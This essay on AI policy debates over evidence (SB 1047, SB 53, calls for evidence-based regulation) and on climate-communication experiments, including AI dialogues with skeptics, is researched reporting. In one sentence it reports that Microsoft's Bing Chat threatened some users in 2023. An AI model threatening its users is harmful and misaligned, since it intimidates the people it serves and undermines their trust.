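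Lofgren accepted that AI needs rules, so her letter is not denial. She argued that the evidence is thin, that present harms matter more, that developers would stop releasing open-source models (which anyone can download and adapt), and that companies might leave California. The argument about evidence doesn't match any of the twelve that Lamb and colleagues listed. It is closest to their question about whether strong measures are necessary, to which Lofgren's answer is "not yet". In the FLICC scheme, it would be an impossible expectation only if nobody could meet the standard of proof in time.

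In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disputed that the evidence was thin. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named weapons as a possible danger of their models, and quoted a biologist who expected AI to be able to create new pathogens soon. Developers had already promised governments to run safety tests, and a federal standards agency had published draft guidance. Wiener wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

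Much of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Lofgren asked for evidence of harm, but conclusive evidence of mass casualties can come only after people have died. Wiener offered evidence that models might soon be able to cause harm, but this was mostly expert forecasts and companies' own warnings. A standard between the two would be a controlled test of whether a model helps untrained people do something dangerous.

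They also disagreed about a checkable fact, the scope of the shutdown rule. Lofgren feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener replied that the rule applied only while the model was in the developer's possession, so it would not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the rule the same way. Lofgren's worry could still apply to businesses that rent access to a model running on the developer's computers.

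After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly. They welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements and its whistleblower protections, but still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They also thought California should leave the subject to Congress. Better evidence about the danger would not remove that objection, so anyone trying to persuade them would have needed to address it separately.

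### The veto and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, and that it did so without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI's abilities were heading. Unlike Lofgren, who had wanted more evidence that the danger existed, Newsom wanted more evidence about which rules would address it.

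Newsom asked experts to help design better rules, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. He also ordered state agencies to expand their work on catastrophic risks, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The experts published their report in 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which builds on the report's recommendations, according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

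SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, and to report severe incidents, as the United States Studies Centre explains. It also strengthens whistleblower protections. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The law has no equivalent of the earlier bill's annual audits or shutdown rule.

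This record suggests that Newsom meant what he said about evidence, because he asked for it, had experts collect it and then acted on it. But a governor who mainly wanted to avoid a fight with the industry might also have vetoed a strong bill and signed a weaker one later. The delay also deprived legislators of evidence, since SB 1047 would have produced audits and incident reports they could have learned from.

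### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Li, published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, because a major law based on a misunderstanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They noted, for example, that existing rules applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, though no solid evidence supported the thresholds chosen.

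They also wanted researchers to measure *marginal* risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what they could already find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot achieves little.

Bommasani and colleagues expected much riskier models in the near future and did not argue for waiting passively. They wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before a model's release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also proposed a "blueprint" matching possible events, such as a model acquiring a particular ability, to policy responses, which people can agree on in advance even if they disagree about whether the events will happen.

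A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion a year, and would prevent $3 billion of damage a year if a certain danger is real. Legislators think there is a 25% chance that it is. The law would prevent 0.25 × $3 billion = $0.75 billion of damage a year on average, which is less than it costs, so they should not pass it yet. Now suppose a cheap reporting rule would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. They could then pass the law only if they needed it, for an average gain of:

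0.25 × ($3 billion − $1 billion) = $0.5 billion a year

Without the reporting rule, they would probably learn nothing by waiting a year and still be at 25%. The calculation leaves out any damage during that year, which could outweigh everything else if the danger is an irreversible catastrophe.

The statement's weakness was its plan for getting the evidence. It listed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on marginal risk, a classification of possible policies, and the blueprint. None had a deadline, and no organisation was responsible for them.

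The group's later work gives more detail on how to collect evidence. In July 2025, 20 scholars, most of them signatories of the original statement, published an article in the journal *Science*. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said that policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed" by the lack of it. He wanted companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, governments to provide incentives for letting outsiders test models before release, and independent testers to have legal protection. He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation in the past. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, take on the job of building agreement.

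### Rules that produce evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to the 2024 statement. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the existing evidence is biased, because the people who produce it decide what to study and publish.

In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Other harms go unnoticed because they are hard to measure. A model's insults against an ethnic group are easy to spot, but subtle associations that put the same group at a disadvantage are much harder to detect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

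Industry influence could sometimes make AI look more dangerous. If Kayser-Bril is right that companies benefit from seeming dangerously powerful, they also have a reason to publicise alarming results. Either bias is a reason to get evidence from people outside the companies.

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, which might turn out to be a mistake, but it is a reason to require the label now, because the label provides information that people lack.

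They propose 15 objectives for process regulation, none of which assumes that any particular risk is real:

| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Build expertise in government | An institute that studies AI risks |
| Find out about each model | Registration; intended uses and basic facts; the developer's risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; a plan to reduce risks; monitoring after release |
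| Find out about each developer | Security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
| Put the documents to use | Access for the public and, without redactions, for the authorities; comparison with other developers' documents in court |
| Learn about problems | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute.

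The distinction would have been useful in the argument over SB 1047. The bill's requirements for tests, audits and incident reports were process rules. Its duty to reduce dangers was closer to substantive regulation, because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Someone who thought the evidence too weak for that duty could have asked Wiener to remove it and keep the rest, which is roughly the compromise in SB 53.

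The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Casper and colleagues would have developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure, while SB 1047 required them to have one. They call the harm from unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with AI's risks, but don't estimate its cost. An independent risk assessment takes much more work than filling in a form. They say the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but a smaller company that made no such promise would still have to take on the extra work.

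Their best argument for compulsory documents is that a company that looks for problems and writes them down may otherwise be worse off than one that doesn't look. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the record in court. A legal duty to document risks would remove the advantage of not looking, although companies could still write reports that reveal very little. Letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's is meant to discourage such reports, but none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined had adopted this measure.

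The two groups agree on more than you would expect from their titles. Both want more transparency, testing and incident reports, and they differ mainly over how soon governments should make them compulsory. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani and another signatory, Dawn Song, for discussions.

### Does similar wording show a similar purpose?

Casper and colleagues made a guessing game of three quotations by removing the subject from each. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom, conceding that the risks might justify a precaution but adding that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

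The statements do sound alike, but the evidence behind them was very different. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and people were dying of it. In 2024 nobody had seen AI cause a catastrophe. Even Transformer, which wanted a law to make companies keep their safety promises, accepted that the claim of no evidence was "broadly true" at the time. (Anyone who repeats that claim now needs to check it against more recent tests.)

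Removing the subject also removed Lofgren's reasons. Her letter to Wiener a week earlier contains almost the same sentence about current evidence. In that letter, the precaution is restricting open-source models, and the next sentence cites a federal report that had just recommended monitoring those models without restricting them.

Business groups then repeated the argument. Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her and complained that the bill emphasised "hypothetical risks". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom. Speakers with different interests were now using much the same words, so a listener has to look at their conduct, as with the six questions on intent.

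#### The missing affiliations

Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 statement did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 signatories. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies, including Li's World Labs. The statement listed only their academic and research institutions. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

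The complaint is fair, because regulation might affect these companies and the statement should have disclosed the ties to policymakers. But "conveniently hidden" implies intent, which the omission doesn't prove. Carelessness is a plausible explanation, since several of the jobs were public knowledge and the *Science* article did disclose company ties, including Li's.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

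People who demand evidence can also supply some, since anyone can send comments when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, then compared businesses with other commenters, adjusting for comment length.

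| Commenter | Number of citations (businesses = 1) | Citations of research articles (businesses = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those sources were websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. The difference in how often the two groups cited research articles was small enough to be due to chance.

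These comments give little support to some scholars' worry that companies gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical information. Businesses also weren't unusual in citing their own material. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and just 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it was preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities.

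Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' low use of evidence "conflicts deeply" with their calls for evidence-based policy. But they did not record which businesses had made such calls, or whether a comment supported or opposed regulation, so their data cannot fully establish the conflict. A website may contain a detailed technical report, and a bad argument can cite many sources. The study also left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Still, it gives regulators a good reason to ask a company that demands evidence what its own tests have found.

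### A test for demands for more evidence

Three questions help to separate a demand for evidence from a way of putting off a decision:

1. What evidence would be enough?
2. Which measures to collect it do you support?
3. When should we decide, even if the evidence is still incomplete?

A good answer to the first question names a result that someone could observe before a disaster. Transformer argues that people committed to evidence-based policy should offer "concrete triggers for action" of this kind. For example, a rule could take effect only if a model becomes able to stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons. The developer would then have to prevent users from getting that advice and protect the model from theft.

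The second question matters because some evidence will never appear unless the law requires it. For example, someone may want to know how often AI systems fail dangerously but oppose mandatory incident reports, which are one way to find out. They may have a good reason, such as the cost to small companies, but then they should be able to suggest another source of evidence.

Setting a date for a decision keeps a delay from becoming permanent. A legislature could require incident reports now and schedule a vote on stronger rules for two years later. Researchers can't always say when they will have an answer, but they can agree to review what they know before the vote.

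The people in the California dispute gave mixed answers:

| | Enough evidence? | Measures to collect it? | A date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, 2024 | Did not say | Welcomed public reporting and whistleblower protection, but opposed the bill containing them | None |
| Newsom, 2024 | Asked for an analysis of AI's progress, but set no threshold | Turned to experts and expanded the state's risk assessments | None, but signed SB 53 a year later |
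| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | Proposed a blueprint of triggers, but did not write it | Supported testing, monitoring and greater transparency | None |

Nobody in the table set a date, but that doesn't mean they were all trying to delay, since people often leave out such details when nobody has asked for them. The test is more revealing in a conversation or a hearing, where someone can ask the questions directly and follow up. A speaker who still won't name sufficient evidence, a way to collect it or a date is asking for an indefinite delay, whatever their reason.

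Supporters of a law should answer similar questions. Wiener could have said which test results would justify relaxing SB 1047, and when the legislature would review it. Bommasani and colleagues were worried about the commitment the bill involved, and these answers would have reduced it.

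## Choosing a reply: what climate experiments found

Someone who has classified an objection and found the step in dispute still has to decide what to say. Climate researchers have tested several kinds of reply, including telling people how many scientists agree, warning them about misleading arguments in advance, correcting those arguments afterwards, and having AI systems talk through individual doubts. Unlike the surveys of delay beliefs, these experiments randomly assigned people to receive a reply or not, so researchers could test whether it changed their views.

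The replies tested in climate experiments usually changed beliefs about climate science more than support for climate policy. This is a problem for anyone answering delay arguments, because the people who make those arguments already accept the science.

Many of the experiments report a standardized effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average with the reply − average without it) / standard deviation

If answers follow a bell curve, *d* also shows how far a typical person moves. An effect of *d* moves someone who would have been at the 50th percentile without the reply to percentile 100 × Φ(*d*), where Φ(*d*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *d*. For example, Φ(0.2) is about 0.58, so an effect of 0.2 moves that person to the 58th percentile.

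### Telling people that scientists agree

The American public underestimates the 97% agreement among climate scientists. In surveys cited in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017), estimates ranged from 57% to 67%. Consensus messaging, which tells people the true figure, corrects the estimate. Some psychologists call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because they expect people who learn the true figure to become surer that climate change is real, then worry more, and then support more action.

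Most of the early experiments took place in the United States, and some found that the message raised support for public action. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested whether this happens elsewhere. They recruited 10,527 people online and showed about a third of them the 97% figure and another third a control message.

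| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Where the middle person ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

The effects shrink with each step away from the message itself. Some simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose beliefs move a fifth as far as people's estimates of agreement, and support for action moves a fifth as far as beliefs:

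0.47 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

Većkalov and colleagues measured that effect on support, 0.02, but the margin of error runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so the true effect could be zero. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, they would have needed about 39,000 people in each group, and they had about 3,500. So the gateway theory may be right and still be of little use to a campaign for a carbon tax.

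Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reached similar figures for beliefs. One of them, which also covered other kinds of message, found no effect on support for public action.

The remaining third of the participants read an updated message, which added that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis. This message came closer to arguing for acting soon, but it increased worry and support no more than the original did. Participants already had a fairly accurate idea of how many experts see a crisis, so most had little to learn from the figure. Reading 88% straight after 97% may also have made experts seem divided.

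Across the 27 countries, people on the right corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus slightly more than people on the left, probably because they started further from the truth. An earlier American experiment had found, by contrast, that consensus messages made strong supporters of free markets less accepting of the science. The samples from the 27 countries were not representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree, but the result is reassuring for anyone who wants to correct a mistaken belief about what scientists think and worries that this will backfire on people whose politics make them suspicious of climate science.

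### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people that someone may try to mislead them, then showing them a weak form of the misleading argument and explaining what is wrong with it. When they meet the full argument later, they should already have an answer.

Cook and colleagues ran two experiments with Americans. In the first, most of the 714 participants read a news article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. People who read only the article estimated scientific agreement at 63.5% on average, compared with 68.9% in a group that read nothing. The average was 70.0% among those who first read how tobacco companies had staged a fake debate, and 86.1% among those who first read about the 97% figure for scientific agreement. On this measure, telling people the number worked better than the tobacco example.

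The second experiment used the Oregon Petition, in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees reject human-caused warming. Half of the experiment's 392 participants first read a text about "fake experts". The text described an old cigarette advertisement that claimed endorsements from 20,679 physicians, and it did not mention the petition.

| Average estimate of scientific agreement | Did not read the petition | Read the petition |
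|---|---|---|
| **No inoculation** | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| **Inoculation** | 50.4% | 51.6% |

The petition lowered estimates by ten points among people without the inoculation but did not lower them among those who had it. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. It was clearer once Cook and colleagues took politics into account, because the petition mainly influenced strong supporters of free markets, and the inoculation prevented that influence.

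Neither experiment shows that inoculation protects support for climate policy, because the misleading texts did not significantly lower average support.

Other experiments combined inoculation with the 97% figure. People who read the figure and then the misinformation were no more accepting of climate change than before, but those who also received an inoculation became more accepting. In a replication published in 2020, researchers waited a week before showing people the misinformation. By then, part of the benefit of the consensus message had faded, but the inoculation still worked. A week is long enough to be useful before a televised debate or a vote, but public arguments about climate policy last for years.

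#### Twenty messages instead of one

An experiment with 6,816 people in 12 countries had much less encouraging results. Most participants saw 20 real tweets from opponents of climate action instead of one misleading text. The tweets included both denial of climate science and delay arguments against measures to reduce emissions. The table compares participants who saw no tweets with those who saw them without any inoculation.

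| Outcome | Effect of the tweets | Where the middle person ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings towards climate action | −0.33 | 37th percentile |
| Work on a task that benefits the environment | −0.24 | 41st |
| Belief in climate change | −0.16 | 44th |
| Telling true climate statements from false ones | −0.14 | 44th |

Feelings towards climate action worsened most. A typical person who read the tweets would feel less favourable towards it than 63% of the people who saw none. This is worrying for supporters of climate policy, because people can keep believing in climate change and still come to dislike the measures against it.

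Six other groups each read a different inoculation before the tweets. One explained the scientific consensus, and another stressed that climate scientists are trustworthy. The others set out the pros and cons of climate action, linked it to moral values, prompted people to think about accuracy, or were meant to create positive feelings about acting. None clearly protected people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour. The researchers could rule out a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

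The experiment could not rule out smaller benefits, some of which would be worth having. The text about positive feelings did best. Within its margin of error, it could have offset anywhere from about 3% to about 56% of the damage to people's feelings. "Almost no protection" is a fair summary of what the experiment detected, but the true effect of that text might be moderate.

After the first tweet, five of the six inoculated groups felt significantly better about climate action than people without an inoculation, but the advantage had largely disappeared by the twentieth. Most earlier experiments had stopped after a single misleading message, which helps explain why their results conflict with this one's.

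#### Avoiding misinformation and resisting it

Chun, Durbin and colleagues, in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, used a version of Cook's text about fake experts. They also added a new measure of whether inoculation affects what people choose to read. In May 2023 they recruited 3,007 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Half read the inoculation and half read about an airline. Participants then chose among headlines on climate change and on the safety of genetically modified food.

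Of those who had read about the airline, 63.6% chose a climate headline that cited real experts. Inoculation raised this to 73.4%, mostly by making the bad headlines less appealing. It had little effect on the appeal of the good ones. It also made people slightly less willing to believe an accurate headline about 90 Nobel laureates who considered genetically modified food safe. They may have taken the laureates for another group of fake experts. A warning about one kind of deception can apparently make people suspicious of honest sources that resemble it.

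Participants then read a misleading petition about either climate change or modified food. The climate petition lowered the accuracy of climate beliefs by 0.087 points on a four-point scale among people who had not been warned, and by 0.054 among those who had. Chun and colleagues conclude that inoculation fails to neutralise misinformation, because the difference between the two drops, 0.033, could easily be due to chance. But their standard error implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.10, so the result is compatible with anything from no protection (a difference of 0) to complete protection (0.087).

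Inoculation also improved climate beliefs by 0.041 points among people who never saw the climate petition. As a result, inoculated people who read the petition ended up almost as accurate as people who had received neither text. Readers of the same data could therefore call inoculation successful because people end up near where they began, or unsuccessful because the petition still made their beliefs less accurate.

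#### Why the results conflict

*Prebunking interventions against climate misinformation* (La Selva, Monacis and van der Linden, 2026) reviews 13 articles published between 2017 and 2025. It concludes that inoculation generally made people less susceptible to climate misinformation, and that combining it with a consensus message produced larger and longer-lasting effects. Evidence for teaching people about particular misinformation techniques was mixed. Only two of the articles followed people over time. Van der Linden helped develop inoculation against misinformation and co-wrote some of the best-known studies of it, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other researchers.

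The number of misleading messages is probably the most important difference between the studies. Some studies also combined inoculation with the 97% figure, and in Cook's first experiment the figure alone raised estimates of scientific agreement more than the inoculation did. The consensus message may therefore explain part of the effect credited to inoculation.

The audience matters too. A German replication of Cook's work found no effect, except a small one among some supporters of free markets. Germans are less divided over climate science than Americans are, so many participants may already have held accurate beliefs that the inoculation could not improve.

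The researchers tested whether the inoculations failed in 12 countries because they didn't match the tweets. A text about scientific consensus, for example, doesn't address the cost of a carbon tax. They found no evidence that matching inoculations worked better. However, all six inoculations were short, general texts that people read once. A longer exercise in which people practise answering a specific argument might work better.

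Some campaigners prefer to expose who is behind the misinformation. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) tested a warning that climate conspiracy theories might themselves be part of a conspiracy. The warning did not significantly change people's estimates of scientific agreement or their intentions to cut their own emissions, compared with a standard warning, exposure to the theories, or a control text. The experiment gives little evidence that accusing opponents of hidden motives would lead people to act.

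### Correcting an argument afterwards

People often hear a misleading argument before anyone can warn them about it. A debunker can then correct the facts or expose the technique. For the Oregon Petition, that means either reporting what surveys of climate scientists show or pointing out that anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign. The 31,000 signatories make up about 0.3% of the 10.6 million Americans who have earned such degrees since 1970, and over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science.

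Schmid and Betsch compared the two approaches in six experiments published in 2019, in which an audience heard someone deny scientific findings, for example on vaccination. Not replying to the denier had the worst effect. Both kinds of correction helped, and the researchers found no evidence that combining them worked better than using one. A speaker with a minute to reply can therefore choose whichever they know better.

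Corrections have a mixed record on divisive scientific subjects. One meta-analysis found that fact-checking a single political claim had an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of corrections to scientific misinformation found no significant effect overall, though results varied widely between studies. Corrections were especially ineffective on polarised subjects such as climate change.

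Replying by exposing a rhetorical technique also requires that the argument use one. Someone who accurately warns that a carbon tax will raise heating bills needs an answer about how much bills would rise and who would receive the revenue.

Even so, skeptics may be easier to reach than people assume. In surveys of Americans, climate advocates predicted that news articles about climate change would not change skeptics' attitudes, and skeptics predicted that the articles would make them more skeptical. When researchers showed skeptics the articles, the skeptics became more concerned, but their willingness to change their behaviour or support policies varied.

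Wording can also affect whether skeptics look at the information at all. *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science* describes an experiment with 2,000 people in which an AI model reworded climate science headlines to better fit skeptical readers' views while keeping the headlines accurate. The new headlines attracted more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most skeptical readers, which shows interest but not necessarily agreement.

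### Comparing 11 messages in 63 countries

Replies are hard to compare when every research team uses different participants and questions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked behavioural scientists to propose messages and then tested 11 of them in one experiment with 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Each participant saw one of the messages or, in the control group, read a passage of literature.

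The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

| Outcome | Best message | Gain over the control group | Same message's effect on tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
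| Belief (0–100) | Making climate change feel close and personal | 2.3 points | Fewer trees |
| Policy support (0–100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points | Fewer trees |
| Sharing information | Alarming information | 12.1% | Fewer trees |
| Tree planting | None | – | – |

A different message worked best on each of the first three outcomes, and all three seem to have reduced tree planting. This may be partly because they took longest, which left people with less time or patience for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other messages, including the scientific consensus, appeared to increase tree planting. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. More recently, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reported that making climate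 change feel closer, or challenging people's urge to defend the existing system, made them more willing to put in effort for the climate.

Alarming information was the most effective way to get people to share climate information, but it reduced support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change. A campaign that judged its success only by shares would have chosen this message and might not have noticed the lost support. Writing to a future generation was safer because it increased policy support among people at almost every level of initial belief.

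The gains in belief and policy support were small, partly because participants' average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so many had little room to increase theirs. The messages also promoted climate action in general and did not answer any particular objection. For example, someone could write a moving letter to a grandchild and still think a proposed carbon tax is unfair.

In a later experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people read either a factual climate report or a personalised letter, written by an AI model, from an imagined person or child in the future. The letters did not increase policy support or willingness to donate to a tree-planting charity compared with the report. This doesn't contradict the tournament, where participants wrote letters instead of reading them, because writing makes people work out their own reasons. The tournament also compared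 the letters with a passage of literature, which would not raise support, whereas a factual report might. The later experiment also can't exclude a small benefit. A gain of 2.6 points out of 100 would equal about 0.16 on its seven-point scale, and the margin of error for the letter from a future person extends to 0.18.

Repeating moral arguments may help. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* reports that people who received moral arguments through an app recorded 34% more civic and political climate action than a control group. These actions included looking up information and talking to others, as well as joining a campaign. The gap was smaller when measured by the number of days with at least one such action, which averaged 18 of 56 in the treatment group and 16 in the control group.

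Environmental organisations often invite people to calculate their own carbon footprint, a tool that BP first promoted. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many strategies and found that this feedback did not change people's behaviour. The finding is relevant to the delay argument that Lamb and colleagues call individualism, because many campaigns ask individuals to take responsibility by showing them their own emissions.

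### Conversations with AI systems

People hold back from supporting climate action for different reasons. Every reader of a leaflet gets the same answer, but an AI system can ask for a person's reason and reply to it.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an early study in which skeptics were disappointed by their chat with an AI system but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus. How much people enjoy a conversation seems to be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

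The most relevant experiment for delay arguments is by Czarnek and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. They asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 had one. The most common, that climate change has natural causes (15%), is denial. The next two, feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worrying about the economic consequences of climate policy (8%), resemble the delay arguments about whether action is possible and whether it is worth the cost.

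The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first group discussed their reservations with an AI system whose goal was to address them. The second discussed an unrelated topic. The third also discussed an unrelated topic and then read about the scientific consensus.

Talking about people's reservation made them less convinced of it, while the consensus message had no significant effect on it. The message doesn't mention energy bills, for example, so you wouldn't expect it to reassure someone worried about them. Both replies improved general attitudes towards climate action, but the conversation did so more, most clearly in people's willingness to make sacrifices. Republicans changed their minds too, though less than Democrats and independents.

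This result is an average across people who were mistaken about the causes of warming and people who were worried about costs, so it doesn't show that the AI system answered every kind of reservation equally well. Facts may settle the first kind of doubt more easily. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having a patient listener for several minutes, which might reduce someone's resistance whatever the listener says.

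About 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. If it kept fading at the same rate, only 4% to 6% would be left after three months:

0.35³ ≈ 0.04 and 0.40³ ≈ 0.06

It may instead level off, and a single follow-up can't show which.

Australian researchers got weaker results. According to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, their AI system's conversations with skeptics had small, inconsistent effects that tended to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that those effects had disappeared completely within two weeks. The Australian team tried to reduce general skepticism, while Czarnek and colleagues targeted one stated reservation. The Australian test was also harder, because its comparison group read about a climate science report instead of making small talk.

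Remshard and colleagues point out that when people in an experiment state a belief, hear an AI system argue against it and then rate the belief again, they can guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly. In Remshard and colleagues' own experiment, participants started the conversation themselves and did not know that they would be tested afterwards on what they knew.

Researchers recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change. Some asked an AI system which personal actions reduce emissions most. This system had accurate figures and instructions to suggest only actions feasible for the person asking. Others used an ordinary AI system, searched the web or did nothing.

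People who used the specialised system were 0.22 standard deviations more willing to take effective actions than those who searched the web, but they weren't significantly better at ranking the actions by impact. Better knowledge didn't explain their greater willingness. The conversation made no significant difference to support for climate policy, but these people were already concerned, so there was little room for support to increase. They also hadn't stated any objection for the AI system to answer.

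Discussing one false claim with people may not prepare them for the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which was not about climate, found that such conversations made people believe false claims less but built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. Inoculation is meant to teach that skill, so the two replies could complement each other. Preparing an audience for an argument it has not yet heard would require inoculation, but discussion would work better for a person who already has a specific doubt.

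### Which experiments tested delay arguments

Most of this research is about denial. The table shows what each reply had to overcome and when the researchers last measured its effect.

| Experiment | What the reply had to overcome | Type | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Većkalov and colleagues | Low estimates of scientific agreement | Denial | Same session |
| Cook and colleagues | A false debate and a petition against the science | Denial | Same session |
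| Replication with a delay | Doubt about scientific agreement | Denial | One week |
| Chun and colleagues | A petition against the science | Denial | Same session |
| 12-country experiment | Tweets against climate science and climate action | Both | Same session |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | No particular argument | Neither | Same session |
| Australian AI conversations | General skepticism | Denial | Two weeks |
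| Czarnek and colleagues | Each person's own reservation | Both | One month |

So only two of these experiments put replies up against delay arguments, and both mixed them with denial. The evidence still gives some guidance.

Consensus messaging suits people who are wrong about what scientists think. It is a poor reply to someone who accepts the science but objects to a policy, because it doesn't address their objection.

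Inoculation has another problem, since it begins by warning people that someone is about to mislead them. That is fair when they are about to see a petition full of fake experts. But an economist who testifies that a policy will be expensive may be honest and correct, so the same warning would be unfair and, if it works, would lead people to discount evidence they needed to hear.

One result from the 12-country experiment suggests a way to avoid this problem. After seeing the tweets, participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and others favouring delay. People whose inoculation had asked them to think about accuracy were better at recognising false statements that favoured delay, by 0.11 standard deviations, but were no more likely to reject the true ones. A good reply to delay arguments should do the same, because many of them are partly true. The effect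 was small, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The researchers found it in an exploratory analysis that tested several kinds of statement, so it could be due to chance.

The inoculation that discussed the pros and cons of climate action came closest to an honest answer about costs. In an earlier study, similar openness about vaccines increased people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The climate inoculation gave no clear protection, even against the first tweet. Perhaps admitting in general terms that climate action has costs doesn't help much when someone has a specific cost in mind.

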